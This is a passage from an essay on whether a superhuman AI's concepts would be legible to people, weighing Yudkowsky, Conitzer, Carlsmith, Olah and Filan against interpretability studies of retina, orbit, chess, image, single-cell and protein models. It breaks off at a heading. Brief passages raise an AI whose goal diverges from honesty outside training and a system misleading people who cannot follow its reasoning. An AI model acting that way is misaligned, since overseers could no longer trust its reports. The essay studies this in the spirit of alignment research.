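Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expects much less overlap between human and machine concepts. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, which Wentworth's post quotes, he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and said it does not think in the concepts people use. His example was GPT-3, a language model that learned from human writing, so he did not think human training data would prevent the problem.

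He was more specific in a comment under Wentworth's post. He sorted concepts by how likely an AI is to share them with people:

1. Overlap is likeliest for purely predictive concepts about the natural world. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI.
2. He expects less overlap as concepts come to involve actions and what things can be used for.
3. He expects least overlap for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them.

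Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. Instead of having one notion of difficulty, it might sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He thinks human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, are both heavily reflective.

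This is much milder than the 2022 passage, since a mind that thinks about electrons is not completely alien. Yudkowsky also guessed that most of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether training can reliably direct an AI towards any intended goal.

Yudkowsky did not mention scientific predictors, but his ordering implies that these three networks fall where he expects the most overlap with human concepts. They predict facts about bodies, and they neither act nor need a concept of themselves. A superhuman general system would also make plans, weigh options and keep track of its own abilities, and some of the concepts people would most want to check are ones he expects to be strangest. If he is right, researchers who could only partly explain a network that sorts photographs should expect to do worse with a system that runs a company.

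But the ordering doesn't fit the record well. If predictive concepts are the most human-like, the retina network's 0.97 should have been easier to explain. One possible answer is that Yudkowsky was describing a different kind of mind. He expected thoughts about electrons in an AI with a broad model of nature, whereas the retina network has no such model and may only be adding up cues. If so, its result was hard to explain because the network was only adding up cues, and the record doesn't test the category he considered easiest.

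*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI and interpretability, takes nearly the opposite view of the danger. It argues that everyday concepts such as "dog" and "table" will probably stay close to human ones in very advanced systems, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, because people keep replacing them with better ones. Physics has changed enormously since ancient Greece, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. A system far ahead of human science might be as hard to follow as a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500.

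The two orderings are partly compatible, because Yudkowsky asks which existing human concepts an AI will share, while the essay is about where a better mind would move beyond them. An AI could have the concept of an electron and also a deeper theory that no physicist knows. The essay adds a category of specialised concepts that exist for one purpose, as "pawn" exists for chess, and says there is little pressure for different minds to share these. The essay does not discuss retina networks, but a pattern of vessel branches that is useful only for guessing sex would fit this category well. The predictors would then be a fairly hard test of legibility, and the record would not be so favourable.

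A reader who replied to Yudkowsky made the best case against him. Human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people, so a system that has to predict people will do so most efficiently by representing what they want, including what they mistakenly say they want. It should therefore acquire even the reflective human concepts. Another reader pointed out that a mind with no human concepts could not learn from human science books and would have to rediscover everything by slow experiment.

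Wentworth answered this argument on Yudkowsky's behalf, although he does not mostly share Yudkowsky's view. He imagined an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. It could work out what a person would say by simulating the person's body, without using the concept of a person. Another participant conceded that no computer could carry out that calculation, and that a real system would need shortcuts of the kind the first reader described. But a less extreme version of Wentworth's answer still holds. Someone who has studied medieval astrology can predict an astrologer's advice without using astrology to make decisions. An AI could represent human concepts accurately in order to predict people, and use quite different ones to decide what to do.

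In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI's options rather than its beliefs. He argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have imagined and could describe only awkwardly, if at all, with human concepts. People cannot give direct examples of such options, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

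Another of his stories, in which the humans may give the ants only information, is closer to the problem of legibility. The humans eventually tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. An ant that used the messages about food to judge how well it could understand humans would have been far too optimistic.

Conitzer writes about how to instruct a superintelligent AI and does not discuss scientific predictors, but his argument helps show that all three cases were easier because people chose the questions. Everyone knew what an output of "male", "Black" or "has Alzheimer's disease" was supposed to mean, even where the concept was socially complicated. They only didn't know how the predictor reached its answer. With a general system that proposes its own plans, people could also be unsure what the answer means.

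Conitzer considers the reply that AI may not have much further to go. On this view, a superintelligent system might understand each subject only slightly better than a talented person could after a lifetime of study, or than a few generations could by working together. Humans, unlike ants, have language and libraries, which keep expanding what they understand. Conitzer finds this version of the reply more plausible than the idea that human brains are already close to the best possible. But it requires that nothing important lies permanently beyond human understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human understanding, since people have made little progress in understanding it intuitively after a century.

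Quantum physics is a better example for the other side. Physicists can name its quantities, calculate with them very precisely and teach students to do the same, but they have no agreed picture of what is going on underneath. Quantum physics does well on the first three of the four grades of legibility and is debatable on the fourth, which is far better than any of the three predictors. If superhuman concepts were no harder to understand than quantum physics, people could learn a great deal about them.

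The ant comparison also assumes a huge gap in ability. A system can outperform the best humans at most intellectual work without being as far above them as they are above ants, and Conitzer acknowledges that many alignment researchers have more modest systems in mind. His argument is strongest for systems well past the human level, and it doesn't establish how far past that level a system's concepts would become hard for humans to understand.

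### The record is too harsh

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to think general systems will be more human-like than Yudkowsky expects. He starts from pretraining, when a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing. To do well, the model has to learn early on what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness", so its later training works on a system that already has those concepts.

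He contrasts this with evolution, Yudkowsky's favourite comparison. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it could not give them the goal of passing on genes, because for most of history no human had that concept. This is less of an obstacle for AI developers.

Carlsmith was writing about what motivates language models, and the contrast with scientific predictors is a natural extension of his argument. The retina network learned from photographs and labels. Nothing in its training pushed it to divide an eye into the parts that an ophthalmologist would, and its training data included no ophthalmology textbooks. Pleiades learned from DNA and chemical tags, not from papers about DNA. If human writing makes a system's concepts more human-like, all three predictors lacked an advantage that a superhuman general system would probably have. Low grades for the predictors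 would then be a poor guide to what people could achieve with the general system.

Carlsmith finds some support in interpretability research, which often uncovers features in language models that people can recognise. He concedes that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects, since researchers tend to report what they can recognise. He also thinks it plausible that current systems are quite alien underneath and that more powerful ones will be at least as alien. He cites transcripts of a model's reasoning that gave him a creepy impression of a strange mind.

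His main argument is that strangeness need not be disastrous. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet are often reliable enough to use. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. The AI could still behave safely if the two concepts also matched in the dangerous situations that arose. That may be good enough for safety, but the mismatch is still a problem for legibility. Researchers who saw the concept at work in ordinary cases would name it "honesty", and the name would be wrong in the cases they had not examined.

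Relying on human writing has a more basic difficulty. Human writing can give a system the concepts people already have, but a superhuman system matters partly because of the concepts people lack. No textbook described the retinal cues for sex before 2018, so a general system that had read every textbook would still have had to find them itself. It is unclear why its new concepts would be any easier for people to learn than a retina network's.

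A partial reply comes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in the discussion under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of his views. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, Olah called his answer wild speculation because he had not been able to examine the program. He thought it must have concepts that human players lack, but he hoped that people could understand them with effort. As systems move further beyond people, he expected their concepts to take more and more work to master but remain extremely useful to anyone who mastered them. On this account, there is no sharp line between concepts people can learn and concepts they can't.

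That reply is part of Olah's account of how concepts go from muddled to crisp to alien as models get stronger, which he drew as a curve of legibility against model strength. The curve starts high because simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, has one weight for each input. The curve dips where concepts are muddled, rises until roughly human level and then declines. Olah found evidence for the rise in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggests that the final decline may only reflect the limits of an unaided human, and that legibility might keep rising or level off for a person with AI assistance.

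A defender of this view has to establish where the predictors sit on the curve, although its far end is conjecture. If they sit in the dip, with confused concepts that a more capable network would replace with clear ones, then their record understates how legible systems near human level would be, and perhaps systems some way beyond it. If they sit on the far slope because they outperform every specialist, then their poor legibility is an early example of what to expect from superhuman systems. The X-ray result suggests the dip, since a network that can use almost any patch of an image doesn't seem to have a single crisp concept. Fragment length suggests a crisp concept that took specialised tools to find.

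*From Observation to Insight* (2026) is one of the few works to discuss scientific models directly, and it gives some support to the idea that they sit in the dip. It reports that sparse autoencoders have found recognisable features in protein models, including binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. But it also describes models that predict well without having learned the underlying mechanism. For example, in an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, a network learned to predict the orbits of planets but did not learn the law of gravity behind them. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is often the model's failure to learn a real mechanism rather than the difficulty of interpreting it.

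If this is right about the retina and X-ray networks, the researchers were looking for an insight that the networks didn't contain. A system that had learned how eyes work might contain one. But a shallow model can still be hard to understand, and a general system could also use shallow shortcuts in many of its decisions. The orbit example shows that good performance doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a mechanism, and this applies to superhuman performance too.

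Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who also hosts AXRP, raised a different objection in his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. A network may use concepts that are easy to understand and still be very hard to read. People easily understand one another's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. Olah's curve describes how clear a model's concepts are, but Filan argues that researchers also have to find them. A stronger model could have clearer concepts that are harder to find because its network is larger.

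Filan doubted Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve for a similar reason. Researchers can study what a unit in a network responds to by searching for the image that activates it most. A wide enough search produces bizarre, unrecognizable images, which suggests that researchers don't really know what the unit represents. Olah's team had made progress by inspecting individual neurons and connections by hand, but Filan did not expect that approach to scale.

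He also proposed a test using Go. By then, players had been able to use superhuman programs for a couple of years and had learned from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the networks. Nobody even knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that people have fully worked out. Filan wrote this before Schut and colleagues examined the concepts of a chess program, and he allowed that people might not have tried hard enough.

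Olah answered doubts about whether such research can succeed by pointing to past progress. By his account, nobody in 2013 expected as much progress on understanding image networks as had followed by 2019, and many people thought it was impossible. His own first three years or so of work included many dead ends. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a related reason to discount failures by scientists in particular. Learning something new from a scientific model takes skill in machine learning, skill in interpretability and enough knowledge of the field to recognise a significant pattern, and few people have all three. The paper predicts more discoveries as the methods improve and become more automated. Most of the retinal and X-ray work made little use of the tools that Goodfire applied to Pleiades, so some of those low grades may reflect the tools of the time.

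Filan's objection still weakens the case for optimism. If the predictors were hard to interpret because researchers could not find their concepts, then making a general system's concepts more human-like would remove only part of the problem. The predictors' record would be too pessimistic a guide to general systems only if those systems' concepts were also easier to find.

### Disagreements that evidence can address

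No experiment on existing systems will show whether the strong principle of explanatory optimism is true, or whether a future AI will be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. But the three forecasts also depend on questions that researchers can study now.

A broader training target could make concepts clearer, based on Olah's curve, or stranger, based on Yudkowsky's ordering. Researchers can compare narrow models with broad ones, and weak models with strong ones, to see which effect is larger.

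Another question is how much the past successes depended on words that scientists already had. Scientists had a name for fragment length before Goodfire began its investigation, but they still have none for whatever makes the retina network outperform the regression. Carlsmith's argument implies that a general system has an advantage here because it learns human vocabulary from the beginning, while Conitzer's implies that people will lack the words where they need them most.

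The remaining disagreement is about who explains the concepts, and why. A general system that taught people what it had learned might overcome Filan's problem of finding concepts inside a network. But *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that a system could more easily mislead people who can't follow its reasoning.

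## Whether a broader training target makes concepts clearer or stranger

The retina and X-ray networks had to predict one or a few labels, while a superhuman general system would have to do thousands of different things well. This difference affects how easily researchers can check an explanation, and may also affect whether the model has a concept to explain.

### Why a narrow target makes explaining easier

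Labels let researchers test their own explanations, as when they compare how well named retinal features predict the label with the network's AUC of 0.97. Researchers have no such check for a general system. If it advises a company against a merger, and they suspect the advice relied on an unfamiliar concept of risk, they have no long list of similar mergers with known right answers to test that explanation against.

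Geneformer and scGPT are models of gene activity in single cells, each trained on about 30 million cells. Both are transformers, the network design behind most language models. Their attention weights set how much the model draws on one gene when it processes another. Some researchers have treated these weights as a map of gene regulation, showing which genes switch others on or off.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether attention between genes reflects regulation, using experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. If it does, strong attention between two genes should predict that turning down one will change the other. Geneformer's attention weights reached an AUC of 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 from the plain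 correlation between two genes' activity. The variance of a gene's activity, which doesn't depend on which gene the biologists turned down, reached 0.881. Three simple statistics of this kind together reached 0.895, and adding the attention weights changed that by −0.0004.

In a second type of cell, attention beat correlation by 0.748 to 0.658, but it again added almost nothing to the simple statistics. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, the units that compute the weights. When Kendiukhov switched off the 50 that best matched known regulation, the AUC fell only from 0.704 to 0.701. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly more. The weights seem to track which genes tend to be active together (co-expression), not which genes control which.

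Kendiukhov acknowledges that no known method recovers regulation on this scale, so there was no way to confirm that the test would have detected it. The result also covers only particular components, not the whole model. Even so, an attractive explanation failed because researchers could score it and compare it with a trivial alternative. Without the experiments, they would have had a plausible map of gene regulation and little reason to doubt it.

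A narrow target can also allow a short explanation. Pleiades represents much about DNA, but nine features accounted for most of its classifier's performance on Alzheimer's disease, so Goodfire could ignore the rest. A single decision by a general system may also depend on only a few features, but researchers would have to identify the relevant features separately for each kind of decision.

### How a narrow target can leave no concept to find

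There may be no short explanation of how the retina network makes its predictions, because well over a hundred weak, unrelated cues could together produce its AUC of 0.97. If it used 117 such cues of equal strength, removing any one would lower the AUC by about 0.0005, and removing half would still leave an AUC of about 0.91.

Such a network is very accurate, but its cues have nothing in common except that they correlate with the label. Researchers could list them all without finding an idea that connects them. This kind of diffuse correlation could explain why the X-ray networks did almost as well with a single patch of the image as with all of it. But a single cause that affected every part of the image would produce the same result, so the result isn't proof of a diffuse correlation.

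Broad training might discourage diffuse correlations. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf argue in *From Observation to Insight* that explaining means finding the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that covers the most observations. A mechanism, in their sense, is a set of variables together with a rule for how they change. An invented example shows why reuse matters. Say that a rule of thumb for one task takes up 10 units of a network's capacity. A general mechanism takes up 100, plus 2 more for each task that uses it. For k tasks, the costs are

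- rules of thumb: 10k
- general mechanism: 100 + 2k

For one task, the rule of thumb requires 10 units and the mechanism requires 102. The mechanism requires fewer units in total once there are thirteen or more tasks, but a model trained on a single label has only one.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily penalize a network for using more capacity, and a large network may have room for thousands of rules of thumb. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf therefore want developers to add explicit penalties for complexity and rewards for reuse. They concede that prediction at a large enough scale might produce some of the same properties without these additions, but they don't test whether it does.

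### Planets and board games

The orbit experiment that Posner, Lei and Schölkopf cite is the clearest case of accurate prediction without the expected mechanism. Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its R² (the share of variation that its predictions account for) was above 0.9999.

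The researchers tested what the network had learned by retraining it on new tasks. They call this an inductive bias probe, after a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. They made 100 small datasets in which the answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities in Newton's theory. They retrained the network on each dataset and looked at its answers for other orbits. A network that already organised orbits by these quantities should give similar answers when the quantities are similar and different answers when they differ, but this one often did the opposite.

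Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to express its answers in terms of the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². On five samples of solar systems the search returned five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

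which leaves out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a model the true quantities directly and ran the same search, it returned Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had piecemeal rules of thumb that worked on one slice of data at a time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were unrelated when training began. After training, the codes still gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86. A network that can't measure distances well is unlikely to compute a force that depends on them.

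Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on plain coordinates, added noise to make the networks robust, and varied how many past positions each one could use. They then probed each network's activity for the dimensions of the ellipse and for the force. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two past positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

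So a network can lack Newton's concept of force and still have Kepler's concept of elliptical orbits, which any astronomer would recognise. This doesn't show that the original network had Kepler's concept, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in a network of their own. Their results are also a reason to be cautious about probes. Even the less readable concept scored about 0.9, so a researcher who had looked only for forces in the long-memory network might have reported finding them.

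All these networks had the same narrow target, and some still formed a clear concept when their design encouraged it, so a narrow target doesn't rule out clear concepts. But the ellipse networks predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the force networks, so training that rewarded accuracy alone would favour the ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force law would do better in situations unlike the training data. A broader target might include such situations.

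Vafa and colleagues found another kind of concept in networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained one network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept the distinctions that its original training rewarded and lost others. Grouping positions by their legal moves is odd for a player but takes only a phrase to explain, so a narrow target can make a concept strange without making it hard to learn.

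Chess gives a less clear result. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues) studies a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers probed its layers for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are secure forward squares for a knight. In the early layers, their best method correctly identified whether a position contained a concept about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers serve only to predict moves and drift towards alien representations.

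A more mundane explanation is that the board layout is still easy to read in the early layers, so a probe may be computing the concept from it. The late layers are close to the chosen move and may no longer contain the reasons for that move in a readable form, so a human concept could disappear after the network had used it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Their best probes, trained on ordinary chess, lost 4 to 11 percentage points, so the probes had probably learned some familiar arrangements along with the concepts. The study covers one network with one target, so it can't show whether a more broadly trained network would have kept more of the human concepts.

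### Comparing narrower and broader models

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from two image models trained on category labels and four foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Then they showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps marking where it responded. Some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others wrote a short description of the feature, and the researchers measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

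| Model | What it learned from | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

Participants did much better than chance on every model, but all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labels. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform well partly through "superhuman" features, which suit the task but are hard for people to understand. If so, broader training makes concepts stranger, contrary to the argument from reuse. Participants were also most confident when they described DINOv2's features, although its scores were among the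 lowest.

However, the models in this comparison differ in more than breadth. People chose the category labels, so the label-trained models had human concepts built into their training target. A retina network that learns only "male" and "female" gets far less of that help. Colin and colleagues also selected the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into everyday categories, which is close to what the label-trained models had learned to do but only a small part of what the foundation models can do.

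Details of training may matter more than breadth. DINOv3's training encourages features that respond to small, definite regions, and it scored almost 9 points above DINOv2, which was trained just as broadly. The gap between DINOv3 and ViT-B was smaller, at about 6 points. Across the six models, the clicking score had a correlation of 0.91 with how local the features were and −0.48 with image classification accuracy, though with only six models the second correlation can't be distinguished from zero. The study therefore gives little support to Olah's idea that concepts become crisper as models approach human level, but it isn't strong evidence against that idea.

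The single-cell models are a scientific example of a fairly broad training target, because they learned to predict many genes rather than one label. In a follow-up, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in five biological databases, under headings such as cell division and DNA repair. Kendiukhov then removed 50 well-labelled features from Geneformer one at a time. For the median feature, removal disturbed the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the label as for other genes, so many of the labels described something the model used.

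A broad target might be expected to reward reusable concepts like these, but gene regulation was still mostly missing. Kendiukhov checked 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, against the experiments that turned genes down. Only 3 produced feature changes specific to the genes they are known to control. In case the autoencoder's training data had been too limited, Kendiukhov retrained it on cells from several tissues, and the number rose to 5. Researchers could name thousands of features in these models, but the models seem to contain little about cause and effect.

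### Telling an absent concept from a failed translation

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf conclude from the orbit and single-cell studies that interpretability is "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", so better tools can't find a mechanism that the model never learned. They also cite a behavioural study in which single-cell models predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did, as one would expect if the models had not learned how genes control one another.

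People may fail to get a concept from a predictor because it has none, or because it has a real one that they can't grasp. Only the second kind of failure is evidence against people's ability to understand a superhuman system.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) conjecture in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that if a model has predictive value, something about it must be explainable or at least partly interpretable. This seems to rule out a successful predictor with nothing to translate. A retina network with an AUC of 0.97 has certainly found real information, but that information could be a list of a hundred slight differences, which would satisfy the conjecture without giving an ophthalmologist a new idea. Gambhir and colleagues also compare interpretability to the length of a model's description. This suggests a practical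 standard by which a model has a concept worth translating if a short description would recover most of its performance, even if nobody has written that description yet.

An experimenter can test for this without already knowing what the concept is. The place to start is a positive control, meaning a model that certainly contains a concept of the right kind. For the retina, researchers could alter photographs so that one subtle feature determines the label, train a network on them, and see whether their tools find it. If the tools miss a planted concept, their failure on the real network means little. Vafa and colleagues had a control of this sort in the model that knew the true masses and positions. Further tests would then give different results in the two cases:

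| Test | The model has a concept nobody has translated | The model has only a diffuse correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild its performance from its own internal features | A few features are enough | It takes a great many |
| Remove those features one at a time | A few removals do serious damage | No single removal matters much |
| Retrain it on a few examples of a related task | It learns faster than an untrained network | It has little advantage |
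| Change the conditions, such as the camera or the hospital | Performance mostly holds up | Performance drops as the cues change |

Unlike distillation into named features, the top row uses the model's own features, whether or not anyone can name them. If a few of these features account for most of the performance but match no human measurement, the translation has failed. However, the number of features that account for most of the performance depends on the tool used to extract them. When Colin and colleagues retrained each of their autoencoders from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the features reappeared.

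The other tests can mislead too. A network may hold several copies of one concept, so removing one does no harm. Testing on a related task helps only if the experimenter correctly guesses what the concept is related to. Changing the camera can hide a real anatomical difference. Agreement between several tests would be much more convincing than any one result, and at least two can agree. In the Othello experiments, the networks whose answers were most consistent with the state of the board also tended to adapt better to new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

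The retina network would be a good place to try this. If a handful of its internal features accounted for most of the 0.97 score and ophthalmologists still couldn't learn what they were, that would be an example of people failing to understand a superhuman concept. But if the score came from hundreds of features with nothing in common, we would learn very little about how well people would understand a system that did have new concepts.

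### Which way the difference points

The record of narrow predictors is too favourable in one respect, because researchers could score their explanations against known answers. They won't be able to do this for much of what a general system does. This difference is fairly certain, since it follows from the fact that narrow predictors have labels. It matters most for the second grade of legibility, reproducing a model's performance from named features, which is hard even to define for a system with thousands of tasks.

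The record of narrow predictors probably makes AI concepts look harder for people to learn than they are. Some of the failures may have involved diffuse correlations with no compact idea behind them, and those shouldn't count as evidence that people can't learn AI concepts. The support for this is only moderate, because it comes from the behavior of the X-ray networks, rough arithmetic about the retina and simulated planets, not from the tests that would settle the question.

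The evidence doesn't yet support the claim that broad training makes concepts clearer. Results from the image models point somewhat against it, and results from the single-cell models point somewhat towards it, but only for features that biologists could already name. A forecaster should give the retinal and X-ray failures less weight, but should not assume that a broader system would have avoided them.

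## Whether an existing vocabulary made the difference

The retina, X-ray and blood DNA models were all built for fields that already had a rich vocabulary, including a term for the fragment length that Pleiades relied on. Yet the three investigations went very differently, so a rich vocabulary is not enough. It's harder to tell whether one is necessary, because all three fields had one. Better evidence comes from protein models, which have thousands of features to name, and from chess, where a superhuman program may use ideas that players have no words for.

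### What a vocabulary gives the explainer

An existing vocabulary helps researchers guess which features to test. The five retinal differences that Delavari and colleagues confirmed were all in the vessels or around the optic disc. A cue that nobody had a word for would have been hard to list as a candidate.

An established term also tends to come with an agreed way to measure the thing, which is what made Yamashita and colleagues' regression possible.

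Older fields also have the advantage of databases in which experts have labelled many thousands of examples. A computer can compare every feature with every label and find which ones occur in the same places, so researchers don't have to guess what a feature means.

### Naming the features of protein models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and biologists have catalogued them for decades. Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database, records details such as which amino acids in a protein bind to a metal and which belong to a recurring pattern called a motif. A protein language model learns from the chains alone, by filling in hidden amino acids.

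Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small protein model called ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. They extracted 10,240 features from each layer and compared them with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Their score combines precision P, the share of a feature's activations that fall on the labelled thing, with recall R, the share of labelled things that the feature finds:

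F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers counted an F1 above 0.5 as a match. In the best layer, about a quarter of the features (2,548) matched at least one concept, and together they covered 143 of the 433 concepts. Across all layers, fewer than 20% of the features had a Swiss-Prot label. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no features matched these biological concepts, so the matches reflect something the model learned.

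Many of the matches are looser than they sound. One feature responds to just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 when counted by amino acid, but 1.0 when counted by domain, as Simon and Zou did. Counting by domain is reasonable, since counting by amino acid gives a precise feature a low score. But the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" names the whole region and doesn't explain why those two amino acids matter to the model.

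The share of features that researchers can name depends heavily on what they accept as a name. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) studied the same small version of ESM-2 but asked only whether a feature matched a label better than chance. They also added descriptions of the local shape of the protein's backbone, using 44 numbers for each stretch of 21 amino acids. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) studied a larger protein model, ESM-C, and a general chat model that they had trained to predict protein shapes from ESM-C's output. They labeled a feature only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot concept on new proteins better than an untrained set of features did. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a more lenient approach, in which GPT-5 agents wrote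 a biological description for every feature.

| Protein model | What counts as naming a feature | Features named |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (small) | Strong match with a Swiss-Prot concept | 25% in the best layer, under 20% across layers |
| ESM-2 (small) | Better-than-chance match with a database label for the whole protein | 56–57% |
| ESM-2 (small) | Better-than-chance match with any label, motif, position or backbone shape | 87–95% |
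| ESM-C | Predicts a Swiss-Prot concept better than untrained features do | 21% |
| RumiFold | Predicts a Swiss-Prot concept better than untrained features do | 14% |
| ESM-C | GPT-5 agents wrote a description | 100% |

The two ESM-C results come from autoencoders with 16,384 features each. One procedure named a fifth of the features and the other named all of them. A language model can always write a description, so the 100% is little evidence of how many features people understand. Setlur and colleagues point out that the figures of 87–95% measure statistical significance, not how well an annotation predicts the feature. A feature typically activates on about 1% of a protein's amino acids, so an annotation can easily beat chance and still predict the feature poorly. A biologist would also not call a combination of 44 measurements a name, although it can distinguish features that share a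 database label.

By the strict standards, most features have no name. Some of them may be real concepts that biologists haven't recognised. Others may be noise, or fragments of a single concept that the autoencoder split. The catalogue may also be short. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs held only about 350 as of 2025, because finding one takes slow laboratory work. Lu and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds because a missing label counts against a feature that may be detecting something real.

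Simon and Zou have some evidence that a feature without a label in the Swiss-Prot database can still be described. They gave the language model Claude information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, then had it describe the feature and use that description to predict the feature's activation on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot was barely correlated with how well its description predicted activation (0.11). One of the described features detects a type of helix that structural biologists have a name for but Swiss-Prot does not mark.

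RumiFold is the most interesting case for a forecast because it is a general language model that learned a scientific skill. Its base model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, but 13.7% of its protein features had labels, compared with 21.3% for ESM-C, which was trained on proteins. Carlsmith's argument might suggest that training on human writing makes a model's concepts human-like throughout, in which case RumiFold's features should have been easier to name. RumiFold did have more features dedicated to active sites, the places where a protein does its work. Of 69 kinds of active site, 19 had their own feature in RumiFold, compared with 7 in ESM-C. Human vocabulary may have helped there, or training on folding and function may have been enough. RumiFold can discuss proteins in English, but it still does much of its protein work with features that nobody has named.

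Lu and colleagues also tested whether the features together preserve the information the model uses. When they replaced the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the accuracy of its answers fell only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.774. They did not measure accuracy with only the labelled seventh of the features kept, which is the experiment that would matter most for legibility. It would test the second grade, reproducing performance from named features, which a long list of names can't establish.

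Larger models seem to contain more of the human vocabulary. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a small version of ESM-2 with one that has 3 billion parameters. The large model's features matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, and the small model's matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. This fits the rising part of Olah's curve. But a model can match more human concepts while most of its features still match none. The large model's autoencoder had 20,480 features and at most 2,677 strong matches between a feature and a concept, so at least 87% of the features had no strong match.

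### The trouble with testing against known names

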